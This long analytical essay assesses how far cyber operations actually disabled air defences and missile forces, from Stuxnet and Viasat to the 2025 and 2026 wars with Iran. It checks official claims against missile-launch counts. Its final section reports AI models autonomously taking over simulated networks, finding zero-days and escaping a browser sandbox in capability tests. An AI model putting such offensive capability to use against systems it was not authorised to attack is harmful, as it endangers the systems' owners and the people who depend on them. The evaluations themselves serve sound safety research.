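The United States had reportedly attacked Iran's missile computers once before. On 20 June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off an air strike but approved a cyber attack. That night Cyber Command disabled computers that controlled rocket and missile launches, according to people who spoke to the Washington Post (Nakashima 2019, *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran*). Two of them said it had been in preparation for weeks, if not months. Axios (2019) cites press reports that the computers, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, stayed down "for some time". Iranian officials said the attack had failed (CFR 2019, *Attack on Iranian computer systems*).

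Senior American officials later told The New York Times that a cyber attack on the same day had also wiped a database the Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. According to a summary by Israel Hayom (2019), nearly ten weeks after the attack Iran was still recovering the data and trying to restart other systems, including military communications networks. If so, some of the damage lasted much longer than the effects of jamming would have.

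The attack on the launch computers closely matches the idea of "left of launch", which is to disable missiles before they are fired. But Iran is not known to have tried to fire anything while the computers were down, so nobody outside Iran can say whether its crews could have launched by hand.

### Israel's opening attack in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began an air offensive against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, which FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the most complex and ambitious in Israel's history. Israeli officials told reporters that Mossad agents had smuggled explosive drones and guided weapons into Iran beforehand and hidden them near air-defence batteries and missile launchers. The weapons struck as the aircraft arrived. Israel released video of some of the attacks, which is decent evidence that agents took part but does not show how much they destroyed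 compared with the air force.

Israeli and American operations had already begun to wear down Iran's air defences in 2024, according to RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence*. The paper also mentions reports that a cyber attack on the computers of Iran's Ghadir radars could have been possible. The Ghadir would have been a sensible target because it is a long-range radar that works at low frequencies, at which stealthy aircraft are easier to detect. But reports that an attack was possible don't show that one happened. The Israeli-linked hacking that outsiders noticed in June 2025 hit Iran's financial system, according to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*.

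After the attack, Iran launched drones but fired no ballistic missiles for eighteen hours. It had reportedly planned to fire 1,000 in response, but by the end of the second day the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, had counted about 200. The institute attributed the shortfall to launchers and silos that Israel had destroyed or damaged, according to Fortune (2025). Israel had also killed the commander of Iran's missile force in the first hours, which probably explains some of the delay.

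When the war ended on 24 June, the Israeli military estimated that Iran had only 100 launchers left. JINSA's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025), from a Washington research group that favours close military ties with Israel, calculated that four more days of fighting might have cut the number to between 20 and 65. With so few launchers, Iran could hardly have fired waves of more than 30 missiles, as it had at the start of the war.

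### A router, a server or something like it

On 21 June American bombers joined Israel's war for one night, striking the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that Pentagon officials immediately acknowledged Cyber Command's support for the strike but gave almost no details.

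*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) gives a fuller account from several unnamed officials. With intelligence from the National Security Agency, the operators picked an "aim point", meaning a mapped node on a network such as a router, a server or a lesser device, in a separate military system connected to the fortified nuclear sites. This let them avoid the more obvious way to stop the anti-aircraft missiles, which was to break into a military system inside one of the sites. An air-defence system depends on many components working together, so disabling one can be enough to stop it. The officials said the attack helped prevent Iran from firing at the bombers. They would not identify the device, and one warned that getting "upstream" in this way can be extraordinarily hard against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea.

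This is the most specific public account of an American cyber attack on air defences. It describes a type of target, a reason for choosing it and an effect, whereas the reports from Caracas mention little more than "radar". It is also believable, because a competent attacker would look for a weak component outside a guarded site.

Still, the bombers had plenty of other protection. Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week, and the B-2 is built to be hard for radar to detect. *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Space Force electronic warfare units also helped. The aircraft hit all three sites within half an hour, so the network needed to fail only briefly. Iran's air defences would probably have stayed silent even if the code had done nothing. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist quoted by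 The Record, considers Iran and Venezuela ideal cases for using cyber operations to help conventional forces, so she would not generalise from them to China.

### The "first movers" of 2026

The larger war began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel more than 750. One of the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

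On 2 March General Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* describes his remarks as the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's part in a major operation. Caine also claimed that the two commands had continued this "layering", the method used over Caracas, throughout the first 57 hours.

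He did not name a network, a radar or a military unit. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) notes the lack of detail, and Cyber Command did not answer Breaking Defense's questions for *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*. It remains secret how long the disruption lasted, how much of Iran it covered, and whether it reached the missile force or only the air defences.

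It is also unclear how much of this was cyber attack. Charles Galbreath, a space specialist at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he suspected Iran was using satellite communications, which American forces would have wanted to block. The Space Force has a small deployable jammer, the Remote Modular Terminal, but using it to block a satellite link would be electronic attack rather than cyber attack. Space Command was also supplying intelligence on Iranian targets, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. targeting Iran's space capabilities early into Operation Epic Fury* (2026), so some of the "first movers" may not have been attacking anything.

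### What outsiders could see

The best-documented cyber operations of the first day helped Israel to find and kill Khamenei. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into them. Israel had hacked deep into the mobile phone networks and into nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, one of which showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked inside Khamenei's compound. Over years, analysts used this material to learn who went where and when. RUSI notes that the CIA also had a human source on Khamenei's whereabouts. When intelligence officials learned that he would meet his advisers on the Saturday morning, the allies moved the start of the war to coincide with the meeting. The cameras and phones helped to confirm that it was going ahead.

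Nearly all of that was espionage, but one part was an attack. Somebody disrupted the mobile phone network around the compound so that the bodyguards could not receive a warning. Such attacks work well for a task like this, which only required blocking one kind of message in one neighbourhood for a short time. However, the account comes from anonymous sources, who do not describe how the network was disrupted or connect the disruption with Cyber Command.

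Other operations were propaganda. Soon after the first bombs fell, hackers used BadeSaba, a popular prayer-time app, to tell Iranian soldiers to lay down their weapons. Others put anti-government messages on the front page of the state news agency, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. There is no sign that these messages stopped anyone from firing a missile.

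About four hours into the attack, Iran's government shut down the internet across the country. Uren thinks this shows a limit on cyber operations in wartime, because the more effective they are, the more likely the victim is to disconnect. He adds that the government usually does this when it fears unrest, so hackers were probably not the only reason. His argument works for traffic cameras and phone apps, but it applies less well to code already inside a military network that was never connected to the internet, because a shutdown would not affect it.

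The effect of cyber attacks will probably fade for other reasons too. Former American cyber operators and military lawyers told Breaking Defense that using access to a system to break something almost certainly means losing that access, along with any intelligence it was providing. They expected Cyber Command to go back to gathering intelligence as the war went on. One said that once the shooting has started, a cyber attack is seldom meaningfully better than ordinary munitions.

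This evidence supports the claim that cyber operations took place and that some of them mattered, but it does not independently show that Iran's radars or missile crews lost contact with their commanders.

### Counting the missiles

*Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Cicurel, 2026), a JINSA paper published a week into the 2026 war, gives the number of launches in the first five days of both campaigns.

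| Day of the war | 2025: at Israel | 2026: at Israel | 2026: at all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 73 | 428 |
| 2 | 200 | 57 | 170 |
| 3 | 105 | 28 | 186 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 108 |
| 5 | 37 | 9 | 42 |

During these days in 2025, Iran fired only at Israel. In 2026 it also fired at the Gulf states and other countries with American bases.

The first row counts against General Caine's claim that cyber and space operations left Iran unable to respond effectively in 2026. In 2025, when the attack opened with drones, agents and aircraft, Iran took eighteen hours to fire its first missile. In 2026, after the cyber and space operations, it fired 428 missiles on the opening day, more than twice as many as on its heaviest day of the 2025 war. On 2 March, the day Caine spoke, it fired 186, more than the day before.

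Iranian missile fire then dropped sharply. Cicurel estimated that Iran had started with 400 launchers, had lost 75 percent of them and would be down to about 70 by 7 March. He predicted that it could lose the ability to hit Israel with its medium-range missiles within days or a week. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced on the sixth day that missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent.

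Iran kept firing missiles for another month. In late March it was firing 20 to 30 a day, according to analysts cited by RFE/RL, although Trump said on 26 March that it had "very few rockets left". JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026) counted 44 missiles on 4 April, 27 on 5 April and 42 on 6 April, before that day was over. It put the total since the start of the war at 2,108. Subtracting the 934 in Cicurel's table leaves 1,174 for the next 33 days, or about 36 a day. Iran fired more than half of the 2,108 missiles after the supposed collapse of its missile force, at a rate not much below that of day 5.

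These counts are rough. Another version of the same paper, JINSA's *Iran's Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026), gives 504 missiles for the first day and 16 for the fifth, which would be a 97 percent drop. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations from 2024–2026* (2026) gives a lower total for the war, a little over 1,400, and about 550 to 570 for June 2025. The sources agree that Iran fired most heavily at the start and never stopped.

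Iran could still do damage with fewer missiles. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by Park and Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, found that Iran's remaining fire was hurting energy facilities in particular, even though some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90 percent of what Iran fired at them. Attacks on Kuwait increased again on day 15. However "respond effectively" is defined, Iran could still hit its neighbours' oil industry and force them to use up scarce interceptors.

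### Why Iran fired less

Iran's supply of launchers limited how many missiles it could fire. It had thousands of missiles but, by JINSA's count, only 400 vehicles and other launchers to fire them from. Each launch reveals a launcher's position to satellites and aircraft, so a crew that fires has to leave quickly or risk losing the vehicle. According to Cicurel, Iran would therefore lose launchers faster if it kept firing, but slowing down to preserve them would put less pressure on its enemies.

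A rough calculation suggests that the loss of launchers accounts for about 320 of the 386-missile fall between day 1 and day 5. On day 1, Iran fired about one missile per launcher. At that rate, the 100 launchers that Cicurel thought were left on day 5 would have fired about 107 missiles, but Iran fired 42. Other causes, including any cyber attack, would account for the remaining difference of about 65 missiles.

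The result depends on what counts as a lost launcher. In early April American intelligence thought that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while the Israeli military thought that only 20 to 25 percent were operational. Iran keeps many launchers in tunnels that it calls missile cities. According to Israel Hayom (2026), when bombs had blocked a tunnel's entrance, Israel counted the launchers inside as lost, while the Americans still counted them as intact. If the American proportion were used for day 5, something other than destroyed launchers would have to explain nearly half of the fall, and blocked tunnels would account for a large part of that.

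Iran dug out the tunnel entrances, and the United States and Israel then began bombing the digging equipment as well as the entrances, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, a Missouri television station. Crews already outside the tunnels had some success firing and driving off before they could be found. Israel reported on day 16 that 70 percent of launchers were disabled, and in early April it put the figure at 75 to 80 percent. Both estimates are close to Cicurel's figure for the first week. Either the early estimates were too high or Iran was recovering launchers about as fast as it lost them. Both explanations would fit Iran's rate of fire, which stayed roughly flat for a month.

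Iran was probably also choosing to fire less than it could. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Express Tribune (2026) that Iran might be preserving its launchers by slowing down and relying more on Shahed drones, which do not need them. Iran was firing some 40 missiles a day in April. If the American estimate of about 200 launchers was right, each launcher fired once every five days on average. Even with some launchers stuck behind rubble, that is slow for crews trying to fire as much as they can.

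The last possible cause is a broken chain of command. Park thinks it may have contributed, especially to the first drop, but attributes the breakdown to the strikes on Iran's leaders, so bombs may have been the main cause here too.

### What is left for code to explain

Iran's launches were heavy at the start, fell steeply and then held at a long plateau. That pattern looks much more like the gradual destruction of launchers, followed by rationing, than like broken communications. The jamming of Ukraine's missile batteries in 2022 worked best in the first hours and wore off as crews reset their radars and moved. If code had cut Iran's launch crews off from their commanders, they would probably have fired little at first and more later.

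Cyber attack could have played a larger role if Iran's crews received their orders before the war. They would then have fired the first barrage even if no one could reach them. With communications down, they might then have waited for a second order that arrived late or never came. The launch figures do not rule this out. But the attack on Iran's communications would still have failed to stop the first barrage, which mattered most, and by April Iran had had five weeks to find another way of passing messages.

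Caine's claim is more plausible for the air defences, and he may have been thinking mainly of those. Many aircraft flew over Iran, and disrupted sensors would have helped them. But American commanders did not act as though the defences could no longer detect aircraft. Park reports that they relied at first on long-range missiles costing around $3.5 million each, which aircraft and ships can launch from a safe distance. As the campaign wore down Iran's air defences, they switched to bombs costing less than $100,000, which an aircraft has to drop much closer to the target. If a cyberattack had completely disabled those defences on the first morning, commanders could have switched sooner.

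Cyber espionage deserves more credit than cyber attack in this war. It helped Israel kill the head of state in the opening strike, and it may have helped locate launchers and radars for the bombers. RUSI similarly judges that cyber operations were almost certainly critical for intelligence but not decisive on their own. The case for cyber attack as a way of stopping missiles is much weaker. It may have saved some aircraft and delayed some launches, but public evidence does not link it to any missile that failed to launch.

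### Iran's missiles since the ceasefire

The first ceasefire began on 8 April 2026. That day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that American strikes had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base". A few hours after the ceasefire announcement, Iran fired 17 missiles at the United Arab Emirates. By the end of June it had fired about 100 more in eight further attacks, including about 30 at Israel on 7 June, according to The Long War Journal's list.

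Blocking the tunnels worked only temporarily. In April, American officials told reporters that Iran could repair or recover some of its damaged and trapped launchers, according to a second report by Israel Hayom (2026). By early May, classified American assessments found that Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). In the Joint Chiefs' terms, the bombs had disrupted those sites without destroying them. The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) reports that satellite pictures in July showed further repairs to the underground bases.

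Something similar may have happened after the 2025 war. Israel's estimate was 100 launchers in June 2025, and Cicurel's was 400 in February 2026. Iran may have built some in those eight months, but it is unlikely to have built 300. More likely, many of the launchers that Israel had counted as lost were buried or damaged, and Iran returned them to service.

The factories suffered longer-lasting damage. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026), a former CIA analyst, counts more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry that Israel and the United States attacked between 2024 and 2026. The attacks concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and final assembly. Lamson thinks Iran can still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts it finished before the war, but will have to rebuild a severely damaged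 industry to make new parts and design better weapons.

By November 2026 Iran was building up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its pre-war rate, according to a Western official cited in *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). It was using stockpiled parts and parts it could still buy abroad through front companies. The same official estimated that Iran had at least 1,700 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month*. *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that American intelligence estimated 1,500 to 2,500, but with low confidence because missiles in storage are hard to track. That would be at least half of Iran's pre-war arsenal, according to Ben Ari (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. Ben Ari also reported in mid-November that Iran had just attacked a neighbouring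 country for the second time in 48 hours.

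## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the seven cases. "Share disabled" and "duration" cover only the effects of code and jamming, as far as outsiders can tell, and exclude damage from bombs.

| Case | Target | Relative strength | Preparation | Share disabled | Duration | Bombs also needed? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Uranium centrifuges | Attackers far stronger | At least two years before first use | About 1,000 of 8,692 | About a year | No | Recovered code; damage inferred from inspectors' counts |
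| Syria, 2007 | Air-defence radars | Attacker stronger | Unknown | Perhaps the whole network | Hours | Yes | Anonymous officials |
| North Korea | Missile tests | Attacker far stronger | About two years from Obama's order | Unknown; seven of eight Musudan tests failed | Perhaps a year, on one design | No | Anonymous officials and the failure rate |
| Canopy Wing | Soviet command links | Peers | Years | Never used | – | Yes, in the plan | Stolen documents, known second-hand |
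| Ukraine, 2022 | Satellite modems and air-defence radars | Attacker stronger, but victim had powerful allies | Disputed; perhaps over a year for the modems | Most active modems in Ukraine; radars north of Kyiv | Days to weeks (modems); a day or two (radars) | Yes | Viasat's investigation; Ukrainian officers |
| Caracas, 2026 | Air defences and power grid | Attacker far stronger | Months | Unknown | Hours | Yes | Official acknowledgement, naming no target |
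| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Air defences and communications | Attackers far stronger | Years for the spying; unknown for the attacks | Unknown | Unknown; the 2025 raid needed about half an hour | Yes | Official acknowledgement; anonymous officials on the 2025 target |

### The patterns and their exceptions

Attackers have usually needed a long time to prepare for a single target. Stuxnet took five years to develop, according to forensic evidence cited in *The Subversive Trilemma*, by the political scientist Maschmeyer. The 2019 attack on Iran's launch computers reportedly took weeks or months to prepare, but RUSI thinks it would have required extensive reconnaissance, because the attackers could probably reach those computers only in person or through a supplier.

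The best counterexample is the March 2022 attack on Ukrtelecom, the Ukrainian landline operator. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, writes that it took only a month to prepare, cut off more than 80 percent of customers for nearly a day and did no damage elsewhere. But the hackers used the login of an employee in territory that Russia had occupied, so the occupation had spared them the slowest part of the work. The company also caused some of the outage by disconnecting private customers to keep the military online.

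"One particular target" can still include many machines. The Viasat hackers had to learn how one management network worked, and through it they reached more than 40,000 modems.

The effects have been partial or temporary. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, repeats a rule he first proposed in 2013, that cyber incidents had been "either widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". The Viasat attack does not fit this rule neatly, since it reached customers across Europe and some were still offline more than two weeks later. Even so, the hackers disabled most of one network but not most of the Ukrainian army's communications, which is what would have mattered to an invader.

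Wherever an attacker needed the effect at a particular hour, it also sent aircraft or missiles. The attacks made without them had no such deadline. Stuxnet took the place of an air strike for years, and in 2019 President Trump approved the attack on Iran's launch computers after calling off a strike. Both times the attackers wanted to avoid a war and could tolerate failure.

*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) explains why commanders would want bombs as well as cyber attacks. Planners can calculate in advance what a bomb will do to a given type of target, and it is just as destructive if the victim knows it is coming. A hacker depends on the victim's own machine, and on the victim not noticing in time to stop the attack. Bombing is less certain than this comparison suggests, because a missile does nothing to a battery that has already moved, but the attacker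 can fire another missile at the new position.

The victims were weaker than the attackers in every case except Canopy Wing, which was between peers and was never carried out. Among the other six cases, Ukraine had the best-prepared defenders, and its missile batteries were recovering by the second day. States also break into their peers' networks to spy on them. Healey notes that Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations by hacking SolarWinds, an American software company, and exploited more than a hundred of them. This shows that a state can get into a peer's civilian networks on a large scale, but it is little evidence that a state could get into a nuclear command system or make one fail at a chosen moment.

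The effect of an attack is also harder to judge when the target was already weak. Iran's centrifuges were breaking before Stuxnet, the Musudan was a rushed design, and much of Venezuela's air defence was not connected to a radar. RUSI observes that the decay of Venezuela's power grid made it easier to compromise, but also made the effects harder to predict and harder to tell from an ordinary failure. The same is true of the centrifuges and the missiles. A well-maintained system would be harder to sabotage, but its sudden failure would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

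Attackers have often been unsure whether they succeeded. American officials could not tell which North Korean missiles they had brought down, if any, and Russian officers assumed the targets they had attacked were destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists the difficulty of predicting effects as one of the main reasons states have used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. The Viasat hackers seem to be an exception. When the company stopped their flood of requests, they switched to attacking particular terminals, which suggests they could see which customers were coming back online.

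Damage from bombing is also hard to assess. In early May 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. A month earlier, Israel had estimated that 20 to 25 percent of the launchers still worked. American commanders had sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites, partly to save their bunker-busting bombs for a possible war in Asia. During the war, as KQ2 reports, the Pentagon published figures for the fall in Iranian launches, not for launchers destroyed. Satellites could photograph the tunnels as Iran reopened them, but they cannot show whether a server has been repaired.

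### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains these patterns by arguing that hackers must choose among speed, intensity and control because they work secretly through somebody else's machine. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of interfering with it.

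Improving any one of these tends to make the other two worse, which is why he calls it a trilemma. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. If they spread to more machines, more owners have a chance to notice. To confine the damage, they have to prepare for longer or settle for a weaker attack. Most operations are therefore too slow, too weak or too unreliable to have much strategic use.

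He tests the theory on five Russian operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. The most informative comparison is between two pieces of malware that the same hackers released in 2017. NotPetya, which destroyed data, took six months to prepare and spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. By one estimate it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company. Its successor, BadRabbit, used much of the same code, but the hackers made its damage reversible and kept the malware from spreading automatically. BadRabbit took twelve months to prepare and affected about 200 targets.

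That fits the theory well, except that about 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is strange for the operation that was supposed to be under control.

The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid fit the theory less neatly. The first took 19 months to prepare, and Ukraine reversed its effects within six hours. The second took 31 months, and Ukraine reversed its effects in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer gives the second attack his highest rating for severity, although it produced only part of the intended effect. If an operation can count as intense because of what the attackers attempted, it is hard to find one that would refute the theory.

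Of the seven cases, Stuxnet best illustrates the trilemma. The 2007 version barely spread and stayed hidden, while the 2009 version copied itself far beyond Natanz and was discovered. The Viasat attack also illustrates it. Maschmeyer thinks the attack most likely took more than a year to prepare, and it disrupted wind farms in Germany that had nothing to do with the war. If Thomas Rid is right that it needed less preparation than people assumed, the example would be weaker, but only on speed.

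The trilemma does not cover jamming, which needs no secret access to the victim's computers. Russia's jammers were quick and powerful. They also disrupted Russia's own radios, but this was due to bad planning and the physics of radio. If Israel only jammed Syria's radars in 2007, the trilemma does not apply to that raid.

The trade-off also sets no fixed limit on what hackers can do. In September 2022 the group behind NotPetya attacked Ukraine's grid again, with precise control and after only two months' preparation. Maschmeyer replies that the hackers had years of experience with the same equipment, and that nobody could separate the effect of their attack from that of the missiles hitting the grid at the time. Both points are fair, but the first means that the trade-off holds only for a given level of skill, and a more skilled attacker can improve on all three at once. Whether AI will let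 attackers do this is therefore an important question for the theory.

Healey objects that every military operation has to balance speed, intensity and control, including the American bombing raids on Germany in the Second World War. Maschmeyer replies that a bomber does not lose its bombs when the enemy spots it, whereas a hacker who is discovered may lose everything. This difference explains why the United States could keep bombing Iran for weeks after losing the element of surprise. Healey is more convincing when he argues that attacks which reach many victims through one shared weakness deserve separate treatment. He points out that NotPetya and Viasat, the most successful of the Russian operations, were both of this kind.

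The trilemma is also mainly a theory about what cyber operations can achieve by themselves. Over Iran in 2025, the Americans needed one component of an air-defence system to fail for half an hour while bombers carried out the strikes. A cyber attack can achieve that even if it is too weak to change the balance of power.

Maschmeyer's view of cyber operations between nuclear rivals is less settled than his theory might suggest. In the original article, he named competition between nuclear-armed peers as one of two settings where cyber operations were most likely to be worthwhile, because open force would be so dangerous. Even so, he expected them to change the balance of power only marginally. In his reply to Healey a year later, he mentioned only long-term, low-stakes competition.

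### How an attack loses its value

Smeets offers a second theory in *A Matter of Time*, which is that cyber weapons can do harm only temporarily. How long they last, he argues, depends on the flaw, the access and the payload, as well as on the attacker and the defender. He thinks this favours great powers and may help explain why states use cyber weapons much less than tools for spying.

A cyberattack can remain useful after its first use. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, explain that the victim must first detect the attack, find the flaw, take the code apart, and write and install a fix. A careless victim may take a long time. A copy of the Stuxnet version that tampered with centrifuge pressure sat on a public malware-scanning site for about five years before anyone recognised it.

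Perishability explains the timing of several cases. Russia's destructive cyberattacks on Ukraine dwindled within weeks of the invasion, as one would expect if Russia was using up access it could not quickly replace. According to RUSI, cyber effects mattered most at the start of the campaign in both Venezuela and Ukraine. A flaw can also lose its value if someone else uses it first. CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* describes how governments that buy the same flaw from a dealer, without knowing who else has it, have an incentive to "use it or lose it".

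An attack can lose its value even if nobody discovers it. Changes to the layout of Iran's cascades would have made Stuxnet's pressure payload useless. In the investigation that Uren summarises, Israeli sources said Israel's access to Tehran's traffic cameras became less useful once the bombing started, because the people it was watching abandoned their routines and went to bunkers.

The theory works less well where attackers do not rely on a flaw that a software update can fix. Both the Viasat attack and Stuxnet did their damage through commands that the equipment was built to obey. Attacks that do not rely on such flaws are common. In *Exploits Were Never the Point*, the blogger arunninghacker cites industry reports in which only about 20 percent of breaches involved exploiting a software flaw and 79 percent of intrusions used no malware. In *Between Two Nerds*, Uren and The Grugq (2026)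 say the debate draws on data published by two members of Ukraine's cyber security agency. Figures for ordinary office networks may not apply to missile batteries, but stolen passwords and trusted commands work in both.

Attackers can also renew a weapon after using it. *Cyber Warfare*, a paper on the infrastructure behind such weapons, points out that they can update malware already inside a target. That is much harder on an isolated network, and Stuxnet's creators could not even recall their code from the controllers.

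Iran is the hardest case to explain with a strong version of the theory. The United States used cyber operations against Iran's air defences in June 2025, let officials describe the method to reporters, and by its own account disrupted Iranian sensors again in February 2026. Either Iran had not fixed the weakness or the Americans had another way in. Jamming skills seem to last too, since what American forces learned about the S-300 in Syria and Ukraine was still useful over Caracas.

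### What the public record leaves out

Successful covert operations may stay secret. fast16 dates from about 2005, and nobody published an analysis of it until 2026. If the second version of Stuxnet had spread as little as the first, outsiders might still blame Iran's engineers for the broken centrifuges.

This bias could produce part of the evidence for the trilemma. Outsiders are most likely to discover a powerful attack if the attackers lose control of it, so power and loss of control will occur together more often in known attacks than in all attacks. The problem is small for blackouts, which everybody notices, but serious for quiet sabotage of a factory or a missile part.

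Failures stay hidden as well, because agencies don't announce that their code crashed or that a router upgrade locked them out. Other operations are planned but never carried out. One was Nitro Zeus, an American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid. As Maschmeyer says, there is no way to know how much of it would have worked. Because both successes and failures can stay hidden, outsiders don't have the figures to tell whether cyber attack is more or less effective than the public record suggests.

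Officials also have reasons to boast. In April 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said of the Islamic State group, "We are dropping cyber bombs" (Brookings, 2018). In *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, Williams (2026) interprets the American statements about Caracas and Iran as signs of an emerging policy of publicising such operations instead of concealing them. The press can then claim more than the officials did. On 22 January Fortune (2026) published an article saying that the Caracas blackout "was not the result of bombed transmission towers or severed power lines", more than two weeks after the power company had reported two wrecked substations. Victims are no more reliable. Syria claimed to have driven the Israelis off, and Iran said the 2019 attack had failed.

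What commanders did is better evidence than what they said. The people who planned the raids on Iran and Caracas presumably knew what their hackers could do, including anything still secret, and they sent jammers, missiles and bombs as well. This shows that they would not risk their crews on code alone. The code may still have been useful, because a sensible commander would add other protection even to a method that worked nine times in ten.

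Secrecy is also not much of a problem for events that outsiders could count. Iran fired hundreds of missiles on the first day of the 2026 war, and Ukraine's batteries were firing again within days of the invasion, so no secret operation can have prevented either. The evidence for Stuxnet's long preparation is strong too, because it comes from the code and from records such as domain registrations.

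The seven cases are not a representative sample, so they can't support a success rate for cyber attacks or an upper limit on the damage they could do. Healey adds that states may have achieved little because they were holding back, and that a government afraid for its survival might take risks that nobody has yet seen.

The record is weakest on attacks between peer states. A state that had found a way into a rival's nuclear command system would have strong reason to hide it, and would probably not use it outside a desperate crisis. The lack of any known attack of this kind is therefore poor evidence about whether a state could carry one out. It also means that no known precedent supports expecting one to succeed.

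## Which parts of such an operation AI can speed up

Every operation in the seven cases began before April 2026. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network by itself. By December, two newer models had done the same to a much harder network in every attempt they completed. Past operations may therefore be a poor guide to how long the next one will take to prepare.

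AI helps most with skilled work on software, such as finding flaws and moving through a network. It helps much less when an attacker lacks secret information, someone inside the right building or a real machine to practise on.

### Learning the target

Models can already work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a modern, fully updated phone. The model reverse-engineered components of the phone's software and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It tried the attack on its own databases before using it on the target, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

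A military could presumably use a model in the same way and save its specialists a lot of time, but it would first need a copy of the enemy launcher's software, either taken from a captured launcher or bought from a spy. Other facts, like the gas-pressure settings at Natanz, may not be in any file, and reading the code would not reveal that a missile crew keeps a field telephone in the truck.

### Finding flaws

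Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, in which nobody had planted a flaw or laid out a route. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July 2026, solved 34. Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. The labels were predictions of difficulty, and evidently rough ones, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

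Astra found several zero-days along the way. One was in a widely used database program and would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between that code and the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would usually need a second flaw.

OpenAI's own specialists got further with the model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In assessments they led, the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human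 help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

Irregular, by contrast, concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies tested different systems, and their results may have differed because experts led OpenAI's assessments. A military would have experts too, so OpenAI's result may be more relevant here.

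Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, which would inflate the score, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is the better guide to how Astra would perform on unfamiliar software.

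All of this was software that a tester can buy or download. Plenty of military equipment depends on such software. Natanz had Windows computers, for example, and Ukrainian army units used a commercial satellite service. But a model cannot search a guidance program written by a state design bureau until somebody steals a copy, and North Korea's Scuds have mechanical guidance with no software to search.

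### Gaining access

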